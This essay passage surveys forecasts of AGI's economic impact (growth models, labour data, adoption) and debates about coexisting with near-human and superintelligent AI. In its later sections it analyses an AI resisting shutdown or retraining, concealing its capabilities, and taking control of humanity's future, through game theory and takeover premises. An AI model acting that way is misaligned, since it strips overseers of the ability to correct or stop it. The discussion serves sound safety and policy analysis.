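That is the gain over the whole decade, or about 0.06% a year according to *Contra Acemoglu on AI*. The April 2024 draft, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), gave 0.71% for the decade. Acemoglu thought even these figures might be too high, because the early evidence came from tasks that are easy to learn and check. AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* illustrates his point by comparing copywriters, who are about 0.17% of the American workforce, with health care workers, who are about 13%.

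The multiplication is correct, but its inputs are based on the language models of about 2023. Under almost any definition, AGI would affect far more than 4.6% of tasks. If AI affected half of all tasks and halved their cost, the same multiplication would give 25%, and the theorem isn't reliable for changes that large. Acemoglu also leaves out any speedup in science. His estimate is therefore a fair reply to people who expect chatbots like those of 2023 to transform the economy within ten years, but it has almost no bearing on AGI.

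Even for existing AI, the estimate depends heavily on the inputs. *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) reports that Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel questioned some of Acemoglu's choices and calculated a gain of 0.7 percentage points a year, about ten times his estimate.

### Why the last tasks decide the matter

The growth models have to account for why 150 years of automation haven't already made growth accelerate. American income per person grew by about 2% a year throughout that period, even as electrification, antibiotics and the internet arrived. A desktop computer now has 100 million times as many transistors as a computer did in the 1970s, but this hasn't made people 100 million times more productive. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, the economist Charles Jones (2026) attributes this to "weak links", the tasks that hold back overall output when others speed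 up. For example, a computer can invert a matrix almost instantly, but a person still has to decide which matrix to invert.

Suppose a law firm spends 100 hours on each case and AI takes over 90 of them. Even if the AI finishes its part instantly, the lawyers still need 10 hours per case, so the firm can handle at most ten times as many cases. The same reasoning for a whole economy gives this formula:

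Y = 1 ÷ (s/A + 1 − s)

Here Y is output as a multiple of today's, s is the share of tasks that machines take over, and A is the factor by which they raise productivity on those tasks. The formula assumes tasks are strongly complementary, so doing more of one is a poor substitute for doing another.

| Share automated (s) | Output if A = 10 | Output if A = 100 | Ceiling as A grows without limit |
|---|---|---|---|
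| 50% | 1.8 times | 2.0 times | 2 times |
| 90% | 5.3 times | 9.2 times | 10 times |
| 99% | 9.2 times | 50 times | 100 times |
| 100% | 10 times | 100 times | None |

With 90% of tasks automated, even machines a thousand times better can't raise output past ten times today's level. Automating another 9% of tasks raises the ceiling to 100 times, and automating the last 1% removes it. History seems to fit this pattern. Jones and Tonetti estimate that if American businesses had automated no new tasks after 1950, but had kept improving the machines they used, they would have missed 87% of their productivity growth up to 2023. The figure is rough, partly because Jones and Tonetti used ChatGPT to judge which tasks firms had automated each year.

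The ceiling of ten assumes that the people whose tasks disappear do nothing else. Erdil and Besiroglu point out that these people could move to the remaining work. If everyone at the law firm shared the last 10 hours of each case, ten times as many people would be doing that work, and output could rise another tenfold, to 100 times today's level. But people would need the skills for the remaining work, and retraining a programmer as a nurse takes years. The true ceiling is probably between 10 and 100 times today's output. A tenfold rise over 30 years would mean growth of about 8% a year, so even an economy with a firm bottleneck could change drastically.

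The effect also depends on how AGI is defined, because a system that could do all cognitive work would still leave the physical work to people. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) describes an illustrative calculation by Jones in which AI replaces all cognitive labour, which makes up half of the economy's inputs, and GDP rises by only 19%. The formula above would give a rise of 100%, so Jones presumably assumed that tasks are even harder to substitute for one another than the formula implies. Good robots could bring the share of tasks automated much closer to 100%. Some tasks would remain because people want a human priest or singer, or because the law requires a human signature. There are also limits unrelated to labour. AI can't create land, and Aghion and colleagues note that physical laws limit the efficiency of power plants.

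In a preliminary paper, Jones and Tonetti simulate how automation might affect economic growth. If AI continues the pattern of past business automation, growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075. If the whole economy starts to automate as unusually fast as the computer industry has, growth explodes and income becomes infinite around 2060. In both cases automation produces ideas that lead to more automation, but growth explodes only when machines take over the last weak links. In *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), Bayesian Investor objects that automation will come sooner than Jones is willing to consider, and predicts growth of at least 30% by 2040, compared with 13% in Jones's fastest scenario.

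Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, attributes much of this disagreement to how seriously each side takes weak links. But slow GDP growth wouldn't prove that little had changed. Coey (2025) argued that AI could make many goods and services vastly cheaper and raise living standards a great deal, even if the remaining work held down overall economic growth.

### "AI as Normal Technology"

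Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, approach the question through the history of technology instead of growth models. Their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) argues that AI will probably change society over decades, as electricity did. They consider AI important, but call it "normal" because they see it as a tool that people can and should remain in control of, and they expect its effects to depend on how institutions adopt it.

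They separate inventing new AI methods from building useful applications and from adoption, when people and organisations change how they work. Invention can be very fast. Applications take longer because developers often discover failures only when people use a product for real work. Epic, which sells software to hospitals, had a sepsis prediction tool that did well in the company's own tests but missed two-thirds of cases when outside researchers checked it.

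Adoption is usually the slowest stage. Factories gained little from electricity for almost 40 years, because owners first had to replace buildings and layouts designed around a central steam engine. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a 2024 survey in which 40% of American adults had used generative AI, but it assisted with only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. They expect adoption to be slowest where mistakes can kill people, partly because regulators and managers have good reasons to be careful.

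It follows that AGI would not have sudden effects, as Kapoor and Narayanan argue at more length in *AGI is not a milestone* (2025). The first nuclear test was an unmistakable event with immediate military consequences, but if a company announced AGI tomorrow, firms would still need to build and test products, train people and rewrite contracts. Narayanan and Kapoor expect that as machines take over more tasks, a growing share of human work will consist of directing AI and checking what it does.

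One answer is that AGI could do much of the work of adoption itself, whereas electric motors could not redesign factories. It could rewrite a company's procedures and train its staff, though a hospital would still need permission to use it. The AI Futures Project's reply, *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025), adds that doctors and programmers began using chatbots at work without waiting for their institutions to decide.

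AI companies can also use their models in their own research, with no outside customer or regulator to slow them down. METR's finding that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled in speed suggests this is already happening. Narayanan and Kapoor's account is much more convincing for hospitals than for AI laboratories.

Competition may weaken the other constraints. Erdil and Besiroglu note that during the Industrial Revolution, England banned skilled workers from emigrating and manufacturers from exporting machines. Smugglers took people, machines and blueprints abroad anyway, and by the 1840s Parliament had given up and repealed the bans.

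The two camps are closer than their titles suggest. In late 2025, Kapoor and Narayanan agreed in a joint statement with members of the AI Futures Project that AI will be a normal technology until "strong AGI" exists, and that strong AGI wouldn't be normal if people built and deployed it in the near future. So someone convinced by *AI as Normal Technology* has good reason to expect slow change from systems like today's, but less reason to expect it from a machine that could do nearly any job. Even slow change can be large, as Jones stressed in a February 2026 talk. He expects AI to change the world much more between 2015 and 2045 than the internet did between 1990 and 2020.

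### What AI had changed by 2026

Software is the natural place to look for early effects because AI is good at programming and programmers adopted it quickly. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, with no matching rise in downloads, according to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (September 2026).

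This looks very much like a weak link. In the formula above, making code 2.8 times faster to write raises output by 30% if writing code is about 36% of the work of releasing a program. The other work includes deciding what to build, testing it and fixing what breaks. The missing downloads suggest that output is also limited by how much time and attention users have for new software.

*Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, August 2026) reports that the share of American firms using AI rose from 18% to 22% in eight months, based on the same Census Bureau question. In McKinsey's survey *The state of AI in 2026*, 40% of companies with revenue above $1 billion were expanding their use of AI agents, up from 27% a year earlier, but the share of respondents who reported any effect on operating profit stayed at 37%. These figures are companies' own reports,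 and McKinsey sells advice on AI.

Price probably isn't the main obstacle. A study of OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, found that the price of using AI of a given quality has fallen roughly a thousandfold, according to an abstract reproduced in Taylor's *Summer 2026 Journal of Economic Perspectives freely available online* (2026). Economists would also expect flat profits early on. The International Center for Law & Economics' *AI, Productivity, and Labor Markets* (2026) explains that firms first spend time and money on new procedures and training, so measured productivity can slow down before it rises. But the same figures would appear if AI weren't very useful to most firms, and telling the difference may take several more years of data.

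The clearest evidence about jobs concerns young people. In 2025, Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen used records from ADP, a large American payroll company, to track employment by age and occupation. They compared jobs in which AI could do much of the work, such as programming and customer service, with less exposed jobs, and adjusted for changes that affected a whole firm at once. Employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed jobs had fallen behind since late 2022, while employment of older workers in the same occupations had held steady or grown.

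A revised version in August 2026 used more data and found that the gap for young workers had widened to 19%, according to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab. It found no widespread displacement of workers. Part of the gap could have other causes, such as technology companies hiring too many people during the pandemic and then recruiting fewer. Adjusting for firm-wide changes helps account for this, but it can't rule out that some firms wanted fewer junior programmers in particular for reasons other than AI. If AI is responsible, employers seem to be using it for tasks they used to give beginners, and it is unclear how people would then become experienced programmers.

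### Health, knowledge, income and purpose

GDP would not capture some of the most important effects. Conversable Economist suggests that AI research on cancer, heart disease and Alzheimer's might give the average person several more decades of healthy life, and that this could matter more to people than economic growth. A cheap cure might even reduce GDP a little by ending years of expensive treatment. But medicine has weak links too. Even if an AI designed a drug in an afternoon, doctors would still have to give it to patients and wait years to learn whether it prevents dementia.

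Faster, Please!'s *A serious paper about the path to superintelligence* quotes Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind predicting nuclear fusion, asteroid mining and an end to scarcity. Genewein and colleagues at DeepMind are more cautious, writing in *From AGI to ASI* that even superintelligence might not be able to cure ageing or restore the climate.

AGI could also greatly increase what humanity knows, though perhaps not what people understand. An engineer can use a mathematical result without understanding its proof, but a proof that only a machine can follow is worth much less to people who study mathematics to understand it.

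Income depends on how much of each job machines can do. Radiologists, whom Hinton expected AI to replace, earn more now than in 2016 because reading scans is only part of their job. Jones argues that automating three-quarters of a job's tasks can raise wages because people become the scarce part of a more productive process. Wages fall when a machine can do the whole job more cheaply, as self-driving cars may do with the work of Uber drivers.

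Workers could therefore end up poorer even in a much richer economy. Suppose output is 100 and workers receive 60 of it. AGI raises output to 1,000, but the workers' share falls to 5%. They now receive 50, while the owners of capital receive 950 instead of 40. A modest tax on the owners could make everybody better off than before, and rich countries already redistribute a lot of income. Redistributing income between countries would be much harder. Aghion and colleagues suggest that poor countries might fall further behind if they couldn't afford the machines. In July 2026 sixteen Nobel laureates joined other economists and AI researchers in a public call, "We Must Act Now", to prepare for AI's effects on the economy.

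Money wouldn't replace everything people get from work. In the early 1930s, Marie Jahoda and her colleagues studied Marienthal, an Austrian village whose textile factory had closed. The villagers had far more free time, but they borrowed about half as many library books as before and gradually dropped out of clubs and politics. They had lost their wages and hadn't chosen to stop working, so people who retire on good pensions may be a better guide to life after AGI. Jones cites retirement as an example of a good life without a job, and expects people to value art, music and sport that involve other people. But retired people have usually had a career first, and we have little experience of what happens to twenty-year-olds who never expect anyone to need their work.

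## Judging what it would mean to live alongside AI near human level

Economists' growth models treat AI as a cheap and able workforce, but people would also have to share courts, markets and governments with it. How that goes depends first on how long AI stays near human level. If it stays there for decades, people could develop laws and habits for it by trial and error, as they did for factories and cars, but eighteen months would leave them little time to learn from mistakes.

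Game-playing programs have sometimes advanced through human skill levels slowly and sometimes quickly. In 1967 the chess program Mac Hack played in tournaments at the level of a modest club player, and Deep Blue beat Kasparov thirty years later. In Go, no program had beaten a professional on a full board without a handicap before October 2015. By May 2017 AlphaGo had beaten Ke Jie, then the top-ranked player in the world.

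AI's general ability may never pass through a stage near human level. Genewein and colleagues expect the first AGI to be superhuman at many tasks from the start, because today's models already are. Anyone who predicts AI near human level should therefore specify which tasks it will do better than people, which it will do worse, and how fast the gaps are closing. These gaps matter because people's bargaining power would depend largely on what AI still can't do without them.

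### Why equal skill would not mean equal power

Imagine an AI exactly as skilled as one good accountant. The accountant sleeps, serves a few clients at a time and needs years to train a successor. The AI's owner can copy it, including whatever it has learned so far, onto any suitable computer and run it all night. Genewein and colleagues list six advantages of digital minds that grow with more computing power:

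- faster input and output
- faster internal processing
- a larger working memory
- the ability to move between computers
- exact copying
- the sharing of experience

When tax law changes, every human accountant has to learn the new rule separately. Copies of one AI model could in principle all learn it from a single update to the numbers inside the model, although in most products today the copies share only written notes.

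A rough calculation with illustrative figures shows how many copies there might be. Suppose a training run takes 5×10^26 operations over 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds. The machines then perform about 6×10^19 operations a second. The finished model produces text in tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and each token takes roughly two operations for every internal number the model uses. If the model uses a trillion of these numbers, each token takes 2×10^12 operations, so a copy that writes 10 tokens a second needs 2×10^13 operations a second.

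6×10^19 ÷ 2×10^13 = 3 million copies

Ten tokens a second is about 450 words a minute, three times the speed of ordinary speech. Each copy of a model could also work 168 hours a week instead of 40, so the machines that trained the model could run enough copies to match the working hours of more than 12 million full-time employees.

The real number could easily be several times smaller. Chips are less efficient at generating text than at training, partly because generating text involves so much time moving data to and from memory. A model ten times as large would cut the count to 300,000, and the company would also need machines for training the next model. On the other hand, a large company owns more machines than it uses for one training run. Wiblin summarises Paul Christiano as expecting that there could soon be billions of AI agents that think much faster than people. That is about a thousand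 times the figure above. Genewein and colleagues estimate that effective computation, which combines better chips, more spending and better algorithms, grows about tenfold a year. At that rate, a thousandfold increase would take three years if none of the extra computation went into larger models.

Three million copies of one model would not be as useful as three million different colleagues. If one copy accepts a forged invoice, the others probably will too. Genewein and colleagues say that human groups gain from specialisation as well as from dividing up work, and that nobody knows how far copies of one model can do the same. Some work, such as a two-year drug trial, also can't be finished sooner by splitting it among more copies. But many kinds of power need only numbers and persistence. A company with a million copies competent in law could answer every letter, contest every fine and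 appeal every ruling, which is more than any court has the staff to handle.

### From AGI to superintelligence

*From AGI to ASI*, published by Genewein and colleagues in June 2026, is the fullest recent account of what might follow a near-peer stage. They define AGI as a system that matches the median person on most cognitive tasks, and superintelligence as one that reliably outperforms tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on one problem with the technology of 2010, and does so at least ten times faster. The 2010 limit stops the experts from building a superintelligence and asking it for the answer. A system that only matched human experts at everything would fall between the two. The upper limit is universal AI, an ideal agent that has the highest possible score on Legg and Hutter's measure but that no computer can run exactly.

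Genewein and colleagues describe four routes from AGI to superintelligence, which developers could follow at the same time. The simplest is to keep scaling up computation, models and data. Even if each copy of an AGI stayed at human level, billions of fast copies might together count as superintelligence. Another route is to replace today's large neural networks with a new method, but nobody can forecast when that will happen.

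The third route is through groups of AIs, such as a fully automated corporation. A human chief executive can talk to only a few people a day, so large firms need layers of managers. An AI chief executive could talk to every worker at once and might do without most of those layers.

The remaining route is recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up the research that produces its successors. Genewein and colleagues distinguish three ways this could happen. AI could write better code and design better chips. It could also produce proofs, software tools and training data that later models reuse. Or a group of AIs could divide up their work and use the resources this saves to specialise further.

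If ability grows in proportion to its current level, it doubles at regular intervals. If it grows in proportion to the square of its level, each doubling takes half as long as the one before. A first doubling that took a year would then lead to infinite ability after two years, because 1 + ½ + ¼ + … adds up to 2. Genewein and colleagues expect shortages and delays to bend any such curve long before that, but they can't tell where. They list seven possible obstacles and something that might offset each:

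| Obstacle | How it could slow progress | What could offset it |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Developers run short of good human writing | Simulations and models' own work |
| Money and resources | Spending, chips and energy can't keep growing so fast | Income from AI and greater efficiency |
| Limits of neural networks | Current methods lack something essential | New methods, perhaps found with AI's help |
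| Harder research | Researchers make the easy discoveries first | Many more artificial researchers |
| Abstraction | Models trained on human concepts can't form new ones | Learning directly from the world, or large groups of AIs |
| Evaluation | Nobody can reliably grade superhuman work | AI that helps people grade it |
| Deliberate slowdown | Accidents or public anger lead to limits | Commercial and international rivalry |

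The growing difficulty of research is probably less of an obstacle than it used to be. Keeping up the historical pace of improvement in computer chips takes about 18 times as many researchers as it did in the 1970s. Training that many people takes decades, but if effective computation grew tenfold each year, a company could run 18 times as many artificial researchers after little more than a year.

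The abstraction problem is harder to dismiss. Genewein and colleagues imagine a model trained on as much text as today's models, but with only the knowledge people had before Newton. They doubt that it could reason its way to general relativity without concepts such as calculus and electromagnetism. If they are right, superintelligence would have to discover new concepts by experiment, only as fast as chemistry and construction work allow. The Riemann proof doesn't settle this, since a model may find brilliant steps using concepts that mathematicians already had.

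The paper's main conclusion is the modest one that nobody can rule out continued acceleration. The paper leaves open how large each obstacle is. It gives a good reason not to assume that AI will stop at human level, but it doesn't forecast how long the near-peer stage will last.

### Whether AI is already speeding up AI research

OpenAI and Anthropic both say that AI speeds up their research, but outsiders can check little of the evidence. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI said in September 2026 that the number of experiments per researcher had reached its highest level in mid-August since the company began tracking it in January 2025. It also said that several teams had stopped holding office hours for researchers with technical problems because AI agents now handled much of that work.

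OpenAI's figures also show how much the agents still depended on people. More than half of the successful tasks that took agents four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention, and this excludes failed tasks. People still chose the research priorities and judged the results. More experiments don't necessarily lead to more discoveries, since some that are easy to start may not be worth running.

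METR's finding that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled in speed is stronger evidence because METR is independent, although it relied on data from Anthropic. A trial METR ran in 2025 also gives reason to distrust people's impressions of their own speed. In it, 16 experienced programmers did 246 tasks on software they knew well, and METR randomly chose which tasks they could use AI for. They took 19% longer with AI but believed afterwards that it had made them 20% faster. The tools of early 2025 were much weaker than today's, so the trial is weak evidence of how useful AI is now, but it is still a good reason to discount the tenfold speedups that employees report in polls.

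Even if AI speeds up AI research, progress may not keep accelerating, because new ideas also get harder to find. If doubling the total research effort more than doubles the efficiency of AI, the next doubling comes sooner, but if it less than doubles efficiency, each doubling takes longer than the last, even if AI does all the research. Nobody has measured this return well enough to know which case applies. Chips and experiments could also limit progress when researchers, human or AI, have more ideas than they can test.

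OpenAI has become more cautious about how soon AI research can be automated. In 2025 it aimed to build a fully autonomous AI researcher by March 2028. The Decoder reports that Sam Altman and Jakub Pachocki, the company's chief scientist, now expect AI to do "a significant fraction" of its research by then, together with human researchers. The Decoder couldn't tell whether the reason for the change was technical or social.

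### Gorillas, bears and citizens

The computer scientist Stuart Russell compares people's position alongside more intelligent AI with that of gorillas alongside people. Gorillas' ancestors accidentally gave rise to a more intelligent lineage, and gorillas' survival now depends on what people decide. People mostly don't hate gorillas, but they want the land for farms and mines. Richard Ngo, another AI researcher, calls the general form of this worry the "second species" argument.

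The comparison is imperfect in several ways. Gorillas didn't design people, couldn't test them first and can't negotiate with them. AI systems learn from human writing, run on machines that people own and depend on people for chips and electricity. They also don't form a species with a shared interest, since two copies of one model may work for rival companies. But most of these differences protect people only while they last. An AI that could run its own power stations and chip factories would need people much less, and designing an AI gives people control over it only if it ends up with the aims they intended.

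Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who later joined Anthropic, uses grizzly bears as an analogy for AI in *Gentleness and the artificial Other* (2024). Timothy Treadwell spent thirteen summers among grizzlies in Alaska and believed he had won their trust, until one killed and ate him. Carlsmith accepts that AI could kill everyone, but he also thinks that fear can stop people from seeing what they have made. An AI may be another kind of mind, rather than a tool or a monster, and might have interests that count morally. He wants people to approach it with curiosity and gentleness without assuming that it will be gentle in return. This is good advice about attitude, and would favour keeping promises made to an AI, for example, but a company can't use it to determine whether a particular model is safe to release.

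In *Symbiosis, not alignment, as the goal for liberal democracies* (2023), the philosopher Simon Friederich objects to the usual goal of alignment, an AGI that always tries to do what its operators want. He argues that such a system would give its operators enormous power, which someone would eventually abuse with catastrophic results. He suggests that democracies should instead let AGI develop over generations, as a shared social project, into something that lives with people without obeying any one group of them. An AGI that refuses to help with a coup is safer than one that helps whoever controls it, but it could also refuse legitimate orders, such as an order to shut down. Friederich's plan would also take generations, while the forecasts of late 2026 put AGI only a few years away.

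Ali Minai thinks a general intelligence needs drives of its own, and it would be odd to expect perfect obedience from such a system. Instead of full alignment, he proposes "bounded alignment", which aims for behaviour that stays within limits people can understand and live with, as they do with dogs and with one another. People already cope with imperfectly aligned humans, but partly because no human can make millions of copies of himself, so a failure rate that people tolerate in a neighbour could be too high for an AI.

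### A game of attack and trade

Peter Salib, a law professor, and Simon Goldstein, a philosopher, have made one of the most specific proposals for coexistence. In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2024) they consider an AI that is powerful enough to threaten people and has aims different from theirs. Each side can attack the other or leave it alone. People attack by switching the AI off or retraining it to have other aims. The AI attacks by taking away people's power to do that. In this version of the game the numbers are illustrative, with people's payoff first:

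| | AI leaves people alone | AI attacks |
|---|---|---|
| People leave AI alone | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| People attack | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If the AI leaves people alone, people get 5 by attacking and 3 by holding back. If the AI attacks, people get 1 by attacking too and 0 by holding back. Attacking is better for people in both cases, and the same is true for the AI. So both attack and get 1 each, although both would have preferred peace. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

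A hopeful reply is that rivals who meet repeatedly mostly settle into a balance short of catastrophe, as the United States and the Soviet Union did. A simple calculation partly supports this. Suppose each side stays peaceful until the other attacks, then attacks forever after. If peace is worth 3 in each round and d is the chance that the game continues after each round, lasting peace is worth 3 ÷ (1 − d) in total. A surprise attack is worth 5 at once and 1 in every later round. Peace is therefore at least as good as attacking whenever d is one half or more.

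But this works only if the victim survives to retaliate, which a decisive first strike would prevent. Even a fairly stable balance may not be good enough. If it has a 1% chance of collapsing each year, the chance of at least one collapse in fifty years is about 39%.

Salib and Goldstein propose changing the incentives instead, by giving AI systems enforceable rights to make contracts, own property and sue. An AI would have little reason to believe a mere promise never to switch it off, since people would gain by breaking it. With these rights, a drug company could pay an AI for a month of research, and the AI could spend the money on computing time. If the company didn't pay, the AI could take it to court. If the AI cheated, it would have assets to lose. Because the deals are small and repeated, each side soon has a stake in the next one.

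Suppose trade adds 4 to each side's payoff when both are peaceful, making it 7. Attacking a peaceful partner still brings only 5, so neither side gains by breaking the peace. Mutual attack also remains stable, because a side that holds back alone does worse. People's best choice depends on p, their estimate of the chance that the AI will stay peaceful. Peace is worth 7p to them and attack is worth 5p + (1 − p), so peace is better if p is above one third. If trade added only 2.5, p would have to be above two thirds, so people need less trust to choose peace when trade is richer.

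The main objection is that the gains from trade may not last. If the AI surpasses people, it gains less from trading with them and risks less by fighting them. Suppose its gain from trade falls from 4 to 1, and its payoff from attacking peaceful people rises from 5 to 8. Its total payoff from peace, including trade, is now 4, so it does better by attacking, however much people still value the trade.

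Economists might answer with comparative advantage, the principle that trade can benefit both sides even if one is better at everything. This gives an AI a reason to trade with people rather than ignore them, but it doesn't rule out taking their resources instead. Suppose that in an hour an AI can write 100 reports or repair 10 machines, while a person can write one report or repair one machine. The AI gives up ten reports for each repair it does itself. If it gives the person five reports to do the repair, both are better off. But if the land and electricity that support one person could run a hundred more copies of the AI, it might gain far more by taking them than it does from the repair.

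Expecting a shift in power can cause trouble before the shift happens. The political scientist James Fearon showed in 1995 that a declining power may start a war it would otherwise avoid, because its rival can't credibly promise to stay restrained after becoming stronger. People who expect an AI to become more powerful than they are have a reason to attack it early, and the AI has a reason to conceal how capable it is.

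Defenders of AI rights can reply that a society of many AIs would need contracts and courts for its own dealings, and that the same law could protect people. That is possible, but strong parties have often followed the law among themselves while breaking their agreements with weaker ones, as the United States did with many of its treaties with Native American nations. Contract and property rights therefore look most useful while AIs and people are near-peers and each has something the other needs. During that time, these rights might also give an AI with odd aims a reason to reveal them and bargain.

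People could lose their bargaining power to other people before they lose it to AI. In *These Parchment Barriers*, Dean Ball argues that political power has always depended on the willing cooperation of soldiers, officials and taxpayers. A government with autonomous weapons and income from data centres might no longer need it, whatever limits its constitution sets.

Some researchers would prefer to prevent the question of AI rights from arising. According to thezvi, a recent paper from the Center for AI Safety proposes to "neutralise" AI systems by removing whatever might give them a claim to rights. He thinks this would damage their abilities and alignment and set people and AI against each other. He would rather not build systems that are dangerous and deserve rights.

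Giving every copy of an AI a vote would raise a problem that contracts don't, because whoever controlled the machines in the earlier calculation could create three million voters by switching them on.

### Whether people should hand over control

In November 2026 the heads of the largest AI companies argued publicly about handing decisions over to AI. According to NDTV Profit's *Dario Amodei Calls 'Human Free Will' Claims About AI 'Absurd'*, Axios had reported that leading executives objected to an idea supposedly widespread at Anthropic, that people should leave some decisions to superintelligent AI. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called it absurd to suggest that he wanted this. Almost everyone who spoke opposed a handover, so the best case for one comes from an essay published in June.

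The pseudonymous blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2026) argues in *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs* that AI could eventually govern better than people. It could be more virtuous, because developers can shape its character deliberately, whereas evolution shaped people's without regard to morality. It could also understand harder problems and decide fast enough to deal with threats that move at machine speed. Bentham's Bulldog wouldn't hand over control yet. People should first have strong evidence that the AI isn't secretly scheming. The AI should also have stable preferences, be willing to revise its values for good reasons, and have succeeded at smaller jobs such as running a company.

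Much of the case depends on how badly people would do on their own. Bentham's Bulldog guesses that a future run on a compromise between reasonable moral views would have less than a tenth of the value of the best possible future, and that an unguided future, the likely result of people staying in charge, would have less than a tenth of that. If both guesses are right, human control would waste more than 99% of what the future could be worth. Someone who thinks people would achieve half of the possible value has far less reason to take the risk.

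Bentham's Bulldog compares a handover to representative democracy, where people also let others decide for them. But voters can dismiss their representatives, and this handover would eventually include the legal system. The essay also proposes a compromise in which people keep the resources near Earth and AI directs the rest of space. This would require some way to hold the AI to the agreement, and Salib and Goldstein face the same difficulty once one side is much stronger.

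Amodei argues that people shouldn't hand government over to AI even if it would govern well. Advocates of autocracy have claimed for thousands of years that it makes better or faster decisions than democracy. He doubts this, but says that even if it were true, people shouldn't give up legitimacy and self-determination for efficiency. He adds that this argument against autocracy "applies word for word against governance by AI". Bentham's Bulldog replies to this kind of objection that, on several plausible views, the quality of its decisions is what makes a system of government good. They disagree about whether self-government has value apart from its results, which evidence about AI's abilities can't settle.

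Amodei also separates governing from particular tasks, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug, which he is happy for AI to do. Some cases are harder to classify. Suppose an AI drafts a city's budget using forecasts that no councillor can check, and it predicts worse results for every change the councillors propose. The councillors still have the final vote, but after a few years they may approve whatever the AI drafts. A useful check is whether they could reject the budget, or replace the AI, without consequences they couldn't accept.

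In OpenAI's *The Silent Consensus*, an essay adapted from a Harvard lecture, Ball describes how this could happen across a whole economy. He heads OpenAI's strategic futures team but was giving his own views. He imagines a company whose AI does the research, negotiates the contracts and allocates the money, so that human managers only slow it down. Its owners have a strong incentive to step back, and competitors have to do the same. People could lose control of commerce this way without anybody deciding that they should. Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover* reports that Altman wants companies to guard against both accidental and intentional transfers of control.

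OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposes limiting how far superintelligence may exceed people. It argues that even a perfectly aligned AI might be a problem, because "something vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control". The limits could rise as safety techniques and people's own abilities improve, but a company would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each threshold. Mint's *‘People must remain in control of future’* quotes Altman as saying that society will soon have to decide how much smarter than people AI should become. If companies kept to such limits, AI could stay near human level for a long time instead of passing it quickly.

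For the thresholds, OpenAI suggests using perplexity alongside other tests. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. A model that gives each correct next token a probability of one in eight has a perplexity of 8, and better predictors have lower numbers. Perplexity is easy to compute and hard to dispute, but it depends on which text people use and how they divide it into tokens. It also misses much of what developers add after pretraining, including tools and better harnesses, so two systems with the same perplexity could differ greatly in what they can do.

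Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, also opposes handing control to AI. The Free Press Journal's *'Humanity Should Not Surrender Control To AI'* reports that he finds it hard to imagine people controlling a superintelligence a thousand times more capable than they are in every field. He criticises the assumption that superintelligence is inevitable and that the only problem is building it safely. He doesn't say whether Meta's work is part of the default path he warns against.

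In a New York Times essay republished by a Bulgarian site (Klein, in *Изкуственият интелект може да ни направи по-богати от всякога*), Ezra Klein asks Americans to imagine a button that would make China supreme in technology and power forever. In return, they would get cures, cheap energy and a life without compulsory work. He then points out that many technologists hope for a similar bargain with AI in China's place. The thought experiment separates wealth from control very well, but some of its force comes from national rivalry, which may not apply to an AI that belongs to no foreign power.

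Keeping people in charge of AI doesn't settle which people should be in charge. In September Altman named two dangers, losing control to AI and letting one company or person use AI to impose its views on everyone else, according to The Free Press Journal's *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'*. Measures against the first danger can worsen the second, as Friederich feared. The Harvard Salient's *Dean Ball and the “Human Chauvinism” Trap of AI* raises this concern about Ball's lecture, objecting that he would restrict knowledge of AI to a trusted few. It also objects that he defends human control without convincingly explaining what people should do with that control.

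Thezvi is also firmly against a handover, but thinks its opponents have not faced how strong the pressure towards one would be. He argues that once somebody has built a superintelligence, every known alternative looks even worse in some way, and that "'Handover is not the plan' is not a plan." He concludes that people who can't find a good plan even for an aligned superintelligence shouldn't keep trying to build one. OpenAI's limits are the beginning of a plan, but they would work only if every leading laboratory kept to them. OpenAI complains that it already makes safety decisions without knowing whether the others follow comparable standards.

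## Testing the argument from AGI to safety work

The main argument for safety work is about an AI with the wrong aims taking control without people choosing to give it up. The executives who argued about a handover in November 2026 were discussing a choice people might make. The main argument has several premises, and a reader can accept some and doubt others.

### The premises

Richard Ngo's *AGI safety from first principles* (2020) turns the comparison between gorillas and people into four claims. Without a concerted effort to prevent it, Ngo sees a significant chance that:

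1. People will build AIs much more intelligent than humans.
2. Those AIs will be autonomous agents that pursue large-scale goals.
3. Their goals will conflict with ours.
4. They will gain control of humanity's future.

Each premise assumes the ones before it. Ngo was most confident in the first, followed by the fourth, the third and the second. He worried that he had relied too much on imagining AI as a person, but he was unsure how else to reason about a general intelligence.

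Eric Drexler, best known for his work on nanotechnology, doubted the second premise. He argued that companies could automate AI research with many specialised tools, and that the whole process could become superhuman even if no tool planned towards a goal. Everitt, Lea and Hutter (2018), in *AGI Safety Literature Review*, report this view and the usual reply, that companies would find agents too useful not to build. The reply has held up well, since the leading companies now sell agents that carry out long tasks by themselves. But an agent that works all night on one firm's accounts still has a small goal, and nobody knows whether future agents will have large ones.

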